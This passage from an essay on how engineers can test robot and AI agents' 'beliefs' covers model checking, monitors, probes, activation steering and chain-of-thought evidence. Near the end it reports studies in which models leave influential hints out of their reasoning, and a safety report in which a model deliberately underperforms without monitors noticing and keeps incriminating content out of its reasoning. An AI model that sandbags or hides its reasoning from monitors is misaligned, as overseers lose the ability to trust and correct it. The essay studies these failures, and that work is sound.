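Dennis and colleagues also had the checker supply the robot's sensor input, rather than simulating a building. Whenever the robot's program requests its perceptions, the checker explores both the case where the robot sees a human and the case where it doesn't. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot visits nine squares in a fixed order and looks once in each. There are then ten possible runs, one for each square where it could see a human and stop searching, and one in which it never sees a human.

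One of the properties they verified is

$$\Box\,(B_s\,\text{can leave} \Rightarrow (B_s\,\text{found} \lor B_s\,\text{area empty}))$$

Here □ means "at every moment" and Bₛ means "the searching robot believes". Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. If a programmer later added a plan that recorded "can leave" whenever the battery was low, the checker would find a run in which the battery ran down after three squares. The engineer would then see that the robot could abandon the search without either belief.

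Here, Bₛ means that a statement is on the robot's list of beliefs or that the program can derive it from the list using its own rules. For instance, one rule lets the robot conclude that the area is empty when it believes every square is empty. FIPA's standard lacked a rule for finding beliefs in a program, and this definition supplies one. It also avoids logical omniscience, since the robot doesn't believe consequences that its program can't derive.

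### From what the robot believes to what is true

A robot with a broken sensor would satisfy the property above. It would search all nine squares, record each as empty, conclude that the area was empty and leave, even if a survivor was lying in the fifth square. The property concerns what the robot will do given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Dennis and colleagues chose this limit on purpose. They argue that nobody can be certain what effects an autonomous system will have in the real world, but that an engineer can establish that it never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This is a sensible check for a program that replaces a human pilot, because we also judge pilots partly by whether they acted properly on the information they had. However, a robot whose obstacle sensor has failed can pass too easily, because it may never believe that anything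 is unsafe.

To prove that the robot actually finds the survivor, they add three assumptions:

- **Sensors:** the robot believes that it sees a human if and only if a human is in its square.
- **Movement:** the robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is there.
- **Survivor:** the human stays in one square.

The model checker has already shown that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in every square. The rest of the proof is short:

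1. If the robot believes at some point that it sees a human, the sensor assumption implies that the human is there.
2. Otherwise it comes to believe that it has been in every square. By the movement assumption it really has been, so at some point it was in the same square as the human.
3. By the sensor assumption, it then believed that it saw the human, which contradicts the start of step 2. So only the first case is possible.

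The proof fails if the human can crawl from an unchecked square to a checked one. The program also breaks the movement assumption each time the robot sets off, because it records the robot's arrival before the robot moves. This is harmless if the robot always arrives quickly. The sensor assumption would be much harder to defend for a vehicle looking for mines under silt.

They also add a second robot, which lifts rubble off the survivor. They check each robot's program separately, then assume that every message from the searcher reaches the lifter. Together, these imply that once the searcher believes it has found the human, the lifter will eventually believe the human is free. The assumption about messages would be false on the Idaho vehicles' unreliable channel unless the searcher kept repeating its message.

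This result holds for a lifter that concludes from having moved some rubble that the human is free. Dennis and colleagues then consider a more careful lifter, whose belief is more reliable because it keeps lifting until its sensors show that the area is clear. They cannot prove that this lifter will ever believe the human is free, because its sensors might never show a clear area. They can prove only the weaker result that it will form the intention to free the human or already believe that the human is free.

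### A verified agent on a working robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used the same language and checker on a real four-wheeled robot intended for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a separate BDI agent monitors for obstacles and can override that software. The robot is required to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent's only plan is to send the stop command when it acquires the belief "too close", and then record the belief "stopped".

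The property they verified is

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{too close} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,B\,\text{stopped})$$

where ◇ means "eventually". This is weaker than the requirement in two ways. "Immediately" has become "eventually", because AJPF can't express explicit time limits, as Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover the last 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The agent also records "stopped" without checking the wheels, so the property would still hold if the brakes failed.

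They got better evidence that the robot stops by moving obstacles into its path in a laboratory. It stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They also used another tool, Dafny, to prove that a model of the component between the agent and the motors replaces every driving command with zero speed after a request to stop. The proof does not cover the code that ran on the robot. In the model, a request to stop lasts until another message cancels it, but they describe the real component as letting the robot drive on once the requests cease.

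*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also recommends checking BDI agents with AJPF, which examines the code that will run on the robot before it runs, so the check doesn't slow the robot down. The paper suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. This could be useful in practice, because a site manager who read "if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped" might ask what happens in the meantime.

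Model checking of multi-agent systems can also be intractable because there are too many cases to check, according to *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025). A vehicle with twenty yes-or-no beliefs can have 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of beliefs. Five such vehicles together can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dennis and colleagues check one agent at a time largely for this reason, so they need assumptions about messages to connect the results.

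### Monitoring a robot while it runs

A run-time monitor checks a robot's messages against a stated property during the mission. As *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) explains, it examines only the current run, so it doesn't have to check the enormous number of possible runs. It therefore can't show that the property would hold in other runs.

Monitors can also test the assumptions behind a proof. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a simulated Mars rover with monitors that checked whether the system satisfied the assumptions used in a formal model. The inspection robot could have a similar monitor that compared the belief "stopped" with the measured speed of the wheels. If the wheels were still turning a tenth of a second after the agent recorded "stopped", the monitor would detect a false belief that model checking could not reveal. However, the monitor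 would rely on the wheel sensor, so it could miss a false belief if the robot skidded with its wheels locked.

Some monitors intervene as well as observe. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitor for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, to handle long tasks such as driving to a place. In its simulated example, a robot with an arm may drive only when the arm is in a safe position, and the monitor rejects any new order to move the arm while the robot is driving. Blocking a message isn't always enough, because the robot carries on with a task even if the monitor blocks a progress report. In that case, the monitor has to cancel the task.

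This gives an engineer some control over a robot's goals without access to its beliefs. The monitor detects that the robot has accepted an order to drive and has neither finished nor cancelled it. A BDI agent might keep that goal on a list and a simpler program might just run the motors, but both could send the same messages.

### Verified programs underwater

Researchers have verified several underwater vehicle programs that don't store explicit beliefs. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024) describes a vehicle controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching set of tasks and conditions. The researchers used a model checker to test properties such as whether the task of holding position is active whenever the battery is low. "The battery is low" is a variable in the program that one could call a belief. As with the rescue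 robot, the check doesn't establish that the variable matches the battery's actual charge.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) includes an underwater vehicle whose Last Response Engine component enforces safety limits to prevent collisions. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes what appears to be the same vehicle, from Britain's National Oceanography Centre, and places this component between the operator and the autopilot. The researchers proved that a model of the component can never deadlock, meaning that it can always take another step. They used a theorem prover because the model contains real numbers, which their model checker couldn't handle directly. This proof provides no evidence about beliefs, because a component that never deadlocks could still misjudge every distance.

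An older project at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested mission orders by having a person play the part of the vehicle. McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2011), in *A Universal Multiphase Mission Execution Automaton (MEA) with Prolog Implementation*, wrote orders with five phases, including searching an area, taking a sample and meeting another vehicle. The program displayed each order, and the person typed yes or no to report whether it had succeeded. These orders allow only eighteen sequences of answers, so the researchers could try them all. They had not yet put this version of the program in a vehicle.

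In one of the tests printed by McGhee and colleagues, the person answers that the vehicle failed to take the sample but got back to base. The program reports "Mission succeeded", as it does whenever the vehicle gets home. The original orders didn't define success, so only the person who wrote them could decide whether that was right. McGhee and colleagues found it very useful for that person and the programmer to discuss such questions.

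### Measuring intention from a policy

A BDI agent's program lists its intentions, but many robots learn their behaviour and have no such list. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure whether such a robot acted as though it intended a certain event. The method is meant for accidents, where it may matter legally whether a machine caused harm by design or by chance.

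They represent the situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each state. From any state, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of the event under the agent's own policy (P_π), and the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable policy could achieve (P_max and P_min). The two measures are

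$$\sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The scope of agency, σ, is how much the agent's choices could change the probability of an event. The intention-quotient, ρ, is how close the agent came to making the event as likely as possible. Suppose a vehicle near a mine could make the chance of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5, and its actual policy gives 0.4. Then σ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and ρ is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75.

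For a sequence of states, they average σ and take a weighted average of ρ, giving more weight to states where σ is larger. States in which the agent could do almost nothing about the outcome therefore have little effect on the verdict.

Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocks its view. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. The car had a quotient of 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, because nothing it did would have changed the outcome much. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Over 21 versions, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which they count as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. Two other driving policies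 had quotients of 0.53 and 0.14 in the same kind of test.

The method doesn't account for the agent's beliefs, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call an intrinsic limitation. An agent that intends to reach a state must believe that its actions are a good way to get there. Suppose a car's camera can't detect people in dark clothing, so the car accelerates towards a person because it believes the road is empty. Its policy may be nearly the best possible for hitting that person, which would give it a high quotient. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim that the method provides only incomplete evidence of intention.

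Varying the scene can help if the investigator varies the right feature. If the car brakes for pedestrians in bright clothing and accelerates towards those in dark clothing, she should suspect its perception. Averaging all the versions would hide this difference, because a quotient near 0.5 might come from a car that is mildly careless everywhere or from one that is very careful whenever it can see the pedestrian.

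### Testing a vehicle's confidence in its position

Many robots also store beliefs as probabilities, unlike the beliefs discussed so far, which a robot either has or lacks. An underwater vehicle typically estimates its position as a mean (its best guess) and a covariance matrix P, which describes how wrong that guess might be. The diagonal of P holds the variance on each axis (the square of the standard deviation), and the other entries describe how the errors on the two axes vary together.

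If an engineer knows the true position, she can test whether the vehicle's confidence is justified. Let e be the error, the difference between the true position and the mean. She calculates

$$e^{\top} P^{-1} e$$

which measures the squared error relative to the uncertainty that the vehicle claimed. Suppose that the vehicle claims a standard deviation of 5 m on each of two independent axes, and the true errors are 15 m and 10 m. Then

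$$\frac{15^2}{5^2} + \frac{10^2}{5^2} = 9 + 4 = 13$$

If the vehicle's stated uncertainty were correct and its errors followed a normal distribution, this number would be below 5.99 in 95% of cases. A value of 13 or more would occur about once in 670 cases, so the vehicle is probably overconfident.

The off-diagonal entries matter when the errors are related. Suppose both variances are 25 and the other two entries of P are 20, which means the vehicle expects an error to the east to come with a similar error to the north. An error of 5 m east and 5 m north then scores 1.1, while 5 m east and 5 m south scores 10. Both errors are about 7 m long, but the second scores higher because it is less likely under P.

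A single high score could be due to chance, so the engineer should repeat the test in separate missions. With two axes, the average score should be close to 2, and over twenty independent missions it should usually fall between about 1.2 and 3.0. A higher average suggests overconfidence, and a lower one suggests that the vehicle's uncertainty estimate is too large. Twenty readings from the same minute would be much weaker evidence, because a vehicle that is 15 m off course now will probably be about 15 m off course a second later.

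The "true" position has errors too. If the tracking system also has a standard deviation of 5 m on each axis, independent of the vehicle's errors, the variances add up to 50 m² and the score falls from 13 to 6.5, only just above the limit. The Idaho lake tests show how accurate the vehicle's estimate was, but without the vehicle's own P they don't show whether its confidence was justified. For example, a vehicle whose estimate is usually 2 m off is overconfident if its P implies errors of about 10 cm.

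At sea, where there may be no independent tracking system, the engineer can compare each new measurement with the vehicle's prediction. For example, if the vehicle predicts that a buoy is 200 m away but measures 212 m, and the expected standard deviation of the difference is 4 m, the score is (12/4)² = 9. This exceeds the 95% limit of 3.84 for one measurement. The test can reveal overconfidence even when the vehicle's true position is unknown. But if the buoy isn't where the chart shows it, the vehicle may adjust its position estimate until predictions and measurements agree, and pass the test with a wrong estimate.

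### Counting the same evidence twice

Vehicles that share estimates can become overconfident even if every sensor works properly. Suppose that vehicles 5 and 7 each sight an object once, and each sighting gives its position along one axis with a standard deviation of 10 m. Vehicle 5 sends its estimate to vehicle 7, which combines the two by adding their inverse variances:

$$\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{50}$$

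The combined standard deviation is √50, or 7.1 m, which is correct for two independent sightings. Vehicle 7 then sends the combined estimate back. If vehicle 5 treats it as new evidence, it counts its own sighting again. The error grows with each message:

| Latest message | Sightings the receiver has counted | Standard deviation it claims |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 7 | 2 | 7.1 m |
| From 7 to 5 | 3 | 5.8 m |
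| From 5 to 7 | 5 | 4.5 m |
| From 7 to 5 | 8 | 3.5 m |
| From 5 to 7 | 13 | 2.8 m |

After the fifth message, the true standard deviation of vehicle 7's estimate is about 7.3 m, slightly worse than after the first, because there are still only two sightings and the repeated merging has given one more weight than the other. The consistency test would reveal the problem, since the squared errors would on average be almost seven times the claimed variance.

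The same thing can happen with coverage figures on a search map. If one sonar pass has a 0.7 chance of detecting a mine, and a vehicle receives reports of that pass from two neighbours and counts it twice, its map will show a detection chance of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 instead of 0.7.

The most reliable fix is for vehicles to exchange the original sightings, each labelled with its source and time, so that a vehicle can discard any it already has. This takes more memory and more messages, which is a serious drawback on a slow channel.

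A vehicle can instead remember what it sent and subtract it from what comes back. When vehicle 7 returns the combined estimate, vehicle 5 calculates

$$\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{50} - \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{50}$$

and correctly stays at 7.1 m. This works if information can travel between any two vehicles by only one route. If vehicle 5's sighting also reaches vehicle 7 through vehicle 3, vehicle 7 can't tell how much of vehicle 3's estimate it already has.

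A third method, covariance intersection, is safe even when nobody knows how much evidence two estimates share. The vehicle takes a weighted average of the inverse covariances instead of adding them:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_2^{-1}$$

where ω is between 0 and 1. Suppose that one estimate has a standard deviation of 5 m east–west and 20 m north–south, and the other has the reverse. With ω = ½, the result is 6.9 m on both axes. Adding the inverses would give 4.9 m, which is right only if the two estimates are independent. If neither original estimate was overconfident, the combined one won't be either. But the vehicle gives up some real information when the estimates are in fact independent.

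### Whether a variable named "belief" is one

All these checks start from parts of the program that its makers call beliefs or estimates. McDermott warned that such names can mislead the people who choose them. A variable called "belief_mine_ahead" may accurately record the seabed and still have no effect on what the vehicle does, just as the magnetic log had no effect because no part of the program read it.

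An engineer can test for this by altering the variable in simulation:

1. Run the vehicle in a situation where the supposed belief ought to matter, such as approaching an object on its route.
2. Return to the same starting point, change only the variable, and keep it changed, since the next sensor reading might otherwise restore it.
3. Compare the two runs. If the variable works as a belief that there is a mine ahead, changing it from "no" to "yes" should make the vehicle keep clear or report a mine.
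4. Repeat this in other situations and with other goals. A vehicle ordered to photograph mines should approach the object in response to the same change.

The change in behaviour has to fit the belief that the variable is supposed to represent. If altering the variable makes the program crash, the program reads it, but the crash is no evidence that the variable means "mine ahead". A lack of change isn't conclusive either, because the vehicle may use a second copy of the variable or read it only in emergencies that the engineer didn't test.

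With a position estimate, the mean and P need separate tests. If the engineer moves the mean 50 m east, the vehicle should steer west to get back on course. The steering program may ignore P, but P can still affect how the vehicle updates its estimate. Suppose an acoustic fix with a variance of 25 on each axis puts the vehicle 10 m east of its mean. If P also has a variance of 25 on that axis, the vehicle moves its mean 5 m towards the fix. If the engineer raises the variance in P to 225, the vehicle moves its mean 9 m. The vehicle therefore treats P as its own uncertainty when it learns from measurements. P would also affect its other decisions if, for example, the vehicle returned for a new fix before entering a narrow channel when P was large.

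In the nuclear inspection robot, the belief "too close" passes this test but "stopped" fails. If an engineer adds "too close" to the agent's beliefs while the floor is clear, the agent will send the command to stop. The agent's only plan never reads "stopped", so the engineer can add or delete that belief without changing anything the robot does, although the property that Benjumea and colleagues verified is about acquiring it. The programmers could give "stopped" a function by taking it from a wheel sensor and adding a plan to cut the power if the belief doesn't appear soon after the command.

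## Reading beliefs in robots and agents run by neural networks

In a conventional program, an engineer can find a variable called "belief", read it, and change it to see what happens. A neural network has no such variable. It has millions or billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. For each input, it uses them to compute more numbers, called its activity, layer by layer until it produces an output. If some of that activity works as a belief that there is a mine ahead, nobody has labelled it, so the engineer has to find it before she can test it. Nobody chose a code for mines either, whereas Rajala and Edwards chose 4, so it is harder to object that the makers supplied the meaning.

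### Underwater vehicles piloted through language models

The earliest systems used a language model, a network trained to predict text, only to interpret orders. In *OceanChat* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 turned a command such as "go through the canyon" into a goal and a set of actions. A conventional task planner put the actions in order, and a motion planner worked out the route, treating any part of the canyon the vehicle hadn't observed as an obstacle. So if the simulated vehicle avoids a side passage, the reason is probably in the motion planner's map, and GPT-4 may have no information about the passage. Georgia Tech's successor, OceanPlan (2024), can revise the plan at every level when something goes wrong. It also ran in simulation.

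*Word2Wave* (Chen, Blow and colleagues, 2024) uses a small language model to program a real vehicle. The model translates speech into seven commands, such as "Move" and "Circle", and the operator checks the resulting route on a map before the vehicle sets off. The model sometimes inserted a command to change depth that nobody had asked for. It receives no information about how deep the vehicle is, so this error should not be attributed to a false belief about depth.

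In newer systems, a network chooses the movements. A vision-language-action model produces actions from camera images and an instruction. *UnderwaterVLA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model to plan the mission while the vehicle is at the surface, and a smaller onboard model to choose each one-second movement. *NereidVLA* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives its network four camera images from the last 1.5 seconds and an instruction. The network produces ten codes, each standing for one of 1,024 small displacements, which together describe a path for the next five seconds. In a laboratory pool where the network had no training, the robot completed 78.75% of its tasks, compared with 47.5% for a general navigation model.

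Other recent designs give the language model less to do. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2026) describes a system that queries the model once per mission for a sequence of steps. Other software then calculates how long each step should last and revises these durations using the vehicle's measured state.

### Text, internal activity and conventional records

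When an engineer says that one of these vehicles believes there is an obstacle on its left, she may be relying on text that a language model wrote, on activity inside a network, or on a conventional record such as a map or position estimate. These sources can disagree, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

In NereidVLA, for example, ordinary software estimates the vehicle's position and uses it to follow the path, but the network never receives the estimate. Reading the estimate therefore doesn't reveal any belief the network may have about the vehicle's position. The underwater model in *USIM and U0* (2025) receives depth, speed and inertial readings, so a faulty depth sensor could mislead the network itself.

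The inputs also limit how long a network can believe something. Suppose the NereidVLA robot turns away from a mine, and two seconds later none of its four images shows the mine. Unless the instruction or something else in view reveals the mine, the network will choose the same path as if the mine had never been there. By the possible-states definition, it no longer knows about the mine. To keep the belief, the robot would need somewhere to store the information, such as a map. An engineer who saw the robot avoid the mine once might easily miss this and credit it with a lasting belief.

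Buchholz and colleagues describe a surface vessel that does have a map. A model that handles both images and text assigns a label to each one-metre square of a chart and records its confidence, which is 0.94 in their example. It correctly classed 96% of 180 test squares as navigable or not. In their design, the label determines what the vessel avoids, and a confidence below 0.7 only flags the square for review. If the label is the same, confidences of 0.94 and 0.75 would therefore produce the same route. The confidence has little of the effect on action that a degree of belief would be expected to have.

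Text can also leave the content of a belief unclear. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes (metal blocks that protect it from corrosion). The vehicle had no manipulator, so it could only inspect the structure. With a list of what each mission requires, the best of the three models answered correctly in all five runs. Without the list, it was right in two. Models often answered that the whole mission was possible.

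Such a model may have believed that the vehicle had a manipulator, but it may instead have believed that testing anodes doesn't need one, or had both facts right and failed to combine them. Ellis and colleagues also found that, without the list, models that correctly answered "partly possible" named the wrong missing component. Asking a model directly whether the vehicle has a manipulator would only produce more text.

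### Training a probe

To examine the activity itself, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from it. Suppose a vehicle's network receives sonar images and messages, and an engineer wants to know whether it represents that there is a mine in cell (175, 35). She could proceed as follows:

1. Run many simulated missions, with a mine in the cell in half of them.
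2. At the same point in each mission, record the activity h of one layer, which is a list of numbers.
3. Find weights w and a constant b for which the formula below gives values near 1 when there is a mine and near 0 when there isn't.
4. Test the formula on missions that she didn't use to fit it, including ones on different kinds of seabed.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A real layer may have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 1.5 and the probe's reading is 0.82.

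If the simulated mines usually lie near cables, a probe that scores highly even on new missions may have learned to detect cables. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a similar failure in probes meant to read whether a language model took a sentence to be true. Probes that worked on ordinary sentences failed on simple negations of them, so they had not learned to detect truth in general.

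A probe may also learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested training a second probe on arbitrary labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the probe is flexible enough to memorise its answers. Another check is to compare the results with those from an untrained network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this for a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. Their probe predicted whether each square was empty and, if not, which player held it. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares for the trained network and 26.2% for one with random weights, so training had made a large difference.

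Researchers have begun to probe robot-control models as well. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, studied OpenVLA, an openly available model, as it controlled a simulated arm picking up and putting down objects. Their probes identified both the arm's actions and the relations between objects with over 90% accuracy at most layers. They did not find the pattern they had expected, in which earlier layers represent the objects and later ones the actions. They also connected the probes to conventional robot software, which used them to monitor the task.

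This is useful for monitoring, but it is weak evidence that the arm has beliefs, because the camera shows whether a bowl is on a plate and a network that processes the image is likely to carry that information somewhere. One could learn more by testing the probe where appearances are misleading. In the underwater case, the engineer could put a harmless decoy in the cell. If the vehicle treats the decoy as a mine and the probe also reads "mine", the probe is probably tracking what the vehicle takes to be there. If the probe instead reads "no mine", it is detecting information that distinguishes the decoy from a mine but that the vehicle isn't acting on.

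### Altering the activity

A network can carry information that it never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on language tasks in which a grammatical property such as tense could not help, but probes could still detect that property in the networks.

To test whether the network uses this activity, the engineer changes it while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as expected. The probe's weights give the direction of the change. In the small example above, subtracting 1.2w from h gives (0.2, −1.6), and the reading drops from 0.82 to 0.18. If the network was using this activity to represent the mine, a vehicle that was about to avoid the cell should no longer avoid it.

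Li and colleagues did this with the Othello network. They altered its activity until the probe read a different piece on one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This happened even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network couldn't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that it used its representation of the board to work them out.

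The clearest results with robots so far concern movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, found patterns of activity in two models that corresponded to words about speed and direction. Strengthening those patterns changed the robots' movements in the expected way, in simulation and on a physical arm. But a pattern for "fast" is closer to an instruction than to a belief. A comparable test of belief could use a robot told to put a bowl on a plate. Researchers would change the network's activity so that it represents the bowl as already on the plate, then check whether the robot stops moving it there.

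An alteration can change the vehicle's behaviour without changing its belief about the mine. A large enough alteration in any direction may disrupt the network, and the vehicle might then swim over the cell by chance. The engineer should therefore try alterations of the same size in random directions, and check that the vehicle still responds normally to other cells. She might also have altered a command to turn instead of the belief. Repeating the test with a different mission, as she would for a labelled variable, would help to distinguish a command from a belief.

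### Four standards for a belief about one cell

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for counting something inside a language model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They had sentences in mind, but the standards can be adapted to the claim that there is a mine in cell (175, 35):

| Standard | What the engineer could test | What would count against a belief |
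|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings when the vehicle has had good evidence about the cell | Readings no better than guesses |
| Coherence | Separate readings for "mine" and "rock" | 0.9 for a mine and 0.4 for a rock |
| Uniformity | The same probe on other cells and other sources of information | It works after a sonar pass but not after a neighbour's report |
| Use | What the vehicle does after she alters the activity | It behaves as before |

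A vehicle with poor sonar will have many false beliefs, so the accuracy test should count an inaccurate reading against the probe only where the vehicle had enough information to form a true belief.

Uniformity is the hardest standard to carry over from language models to robots. A language model meets it if it represents truth in the same way whatever a sentence is about. A vehicle can't represent a mine in cell (175, 35) in exactly the same way as a mine in cell (20, 10), or it couldn't tell which one to avoid. A reasonable version of the standard would require a single probe for the whole map, with a cell's coordinates and the network's activity as inputs. If the engineer needs a separately trained probe for each of 40,000 cells, she has little reason to think she has found a single system of belief about the seabed.

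The Idaho vehicles' old map meets the standards of coherence, uniformity and use, because it allows only one code per cell, uses the same codes throughout and guides the leader's orders. How well it meets the fourth standard, accuracy, depends on the sensors and the channel. Someone who denies that those vehicles had beliefs will therefore also want a neural network to meet more than these four standards. For everyone else, the standards replace a vague question with tests that a network can pass or fail.

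### Facts implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false statements in language models and measured how deeply the models believed them. They therefore had an independent idea of what the belief ought to be, which research on machine beliefs usually lacks.

They compared several ways of implanting a statement: including it in the model's instructions, editing the weights that seemed to store the relevant fact, and training the model further on documents written by another language model that took the statement for granted. They then tested whether the statement affected answers several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether the model stood by it when challenged or asked to scrutinise its own answer. Finally, they used probes to compare the model's representations of the implanted statement with those of facts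 it had learned in the ordinary way.

Instructing the models or editing their weights produced only shallow belief by these measures. Training on documents often produced beliefs that behaved much like ordinary knowledge, but it worked less well for statements that contradicted basic facts about the world. The models gave up those beliefs more easily and represented them differently from ordinary knowledge.

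A similar experiment could show whether a vehicle's language-model planner believes a general claim or merely repeats it. Suppose an engineer trains the planner on documents containing the claim that a certain type of mine can't detect electric motors. If the planner believes the claim, it should plan closer passes over such mines, estimate shorter missions and budget less battery power, even when no one mentions the claim. If it can only recite the claim, its plans will stay the same.

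The results apply less directly to a belief about one cell. A vehicle usually learns that a cell contains a mine from a sonar image or a message, so the information is in the network's current input, not its weights. This is more like putting a statement in the instructions, which produced shallow belief. However, a vehicle should give up a report received over a noisy channel when a second inspection contradicts it. Resistance to challenge measures how entrenched a belief is, and a vehicle can believe something while still being able to revise it.

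### Doubts about belief in language models

Some critics think such tests are misdirected because language models don't believe anything. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model only calculates which words are likely to follow others. If someone asks it who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", it has found a likely continuation but has no contact with the world that would let it correct a mistake. Shanahan thinks talk of belief becomes more natural when a system can check its statements against the world and revise them.

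By that standard, a model piloting a vehicle is a better candidate for belief than the same model answering questions. OceanChat's vehicle checks its surroundings and changes its plan if the way is blocked. But the planner makes that change, while GPT-4 only interprets the command. The whole vehicle may therefore meet Shanahan's condition even if its language model doesn't.

Levinstein and Herrmann criticised the early probes, but they also reject the argument that predicting words rules out belief. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people will write, much as keeping track of the board helped the Othello network predict moves. Researchers have to test whether a particular model does this. Levinstein and Herrmann's results show that such tests can fail even if the model has beliefs, because the probe may have found something else.

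In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. He challenges them to build a "thought logging" system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. The log could be useful even if researchers have not settled whether the attitudes are beliefs in the full human sense.

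For a vehicle, one line of the log might be "believes with 90% confidence that there is a mine in cell (175, 35)", and another "wants vehicle 5 to inspect it". Current methods supply only parts of such a log. With a probe, engineers can test only for propositions they thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many simpler features, can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. But engineers can't tell from an active "mine" feature whether the network represents that there is a mine, that there isn't one, or that someone asked about mines.

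### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the closest thing to a ready-made thought log, because it consists of whole sentences that nobody had to choose in advance. Wang and colleagues require the on-board model in UnderwaterVLA to output a reason for each movement, so that people can trace the vehicle's intent and diagnose failures. In their example, the output describes an obstacle on the left and then gives the decision to turn right.

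A language model writes its output in order, so a reason written before a decision can influence that decision. An engineer can test whether it does by changing "left" to "right" in the reason given for a right turn and letting the model continue from there. If the vehicle still turns right, the reason probably wasn't guiding it. If the vehicle turns left, the reason had an effect, though the model may also have relied on things it didn't write down.

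Such a test would be useful in one episode that Wang and colleagues describe. In murky water, the vehicle stopped after the third stage of a four-stage plan. They explain that the on-board model judged the vehicle to be at a safe distance already, so the fourth stage was unnecessary. That is plausible, but a model that had lost sight of the target might also have stopped. Moving the target farther away before the third stage ended would help distinguish these explanations, because only a vehicle monitoring the distance should continue.

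A language model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

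More capable models may also be better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it does so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in unrelated text, but concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

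Design changes could make written reasoning even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a network passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Engineers would then depend more on probes and alterations, and have less text to suggest what to look for.

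Written reasoning is better at supporting the ascription of a belief than at ruling it out. If a vehicle's model writes that a cell contains a mine and the vehicle then avoids that cell, both the text and the behavior support ascribing that belief. But a model may represent a mine without writing about it.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

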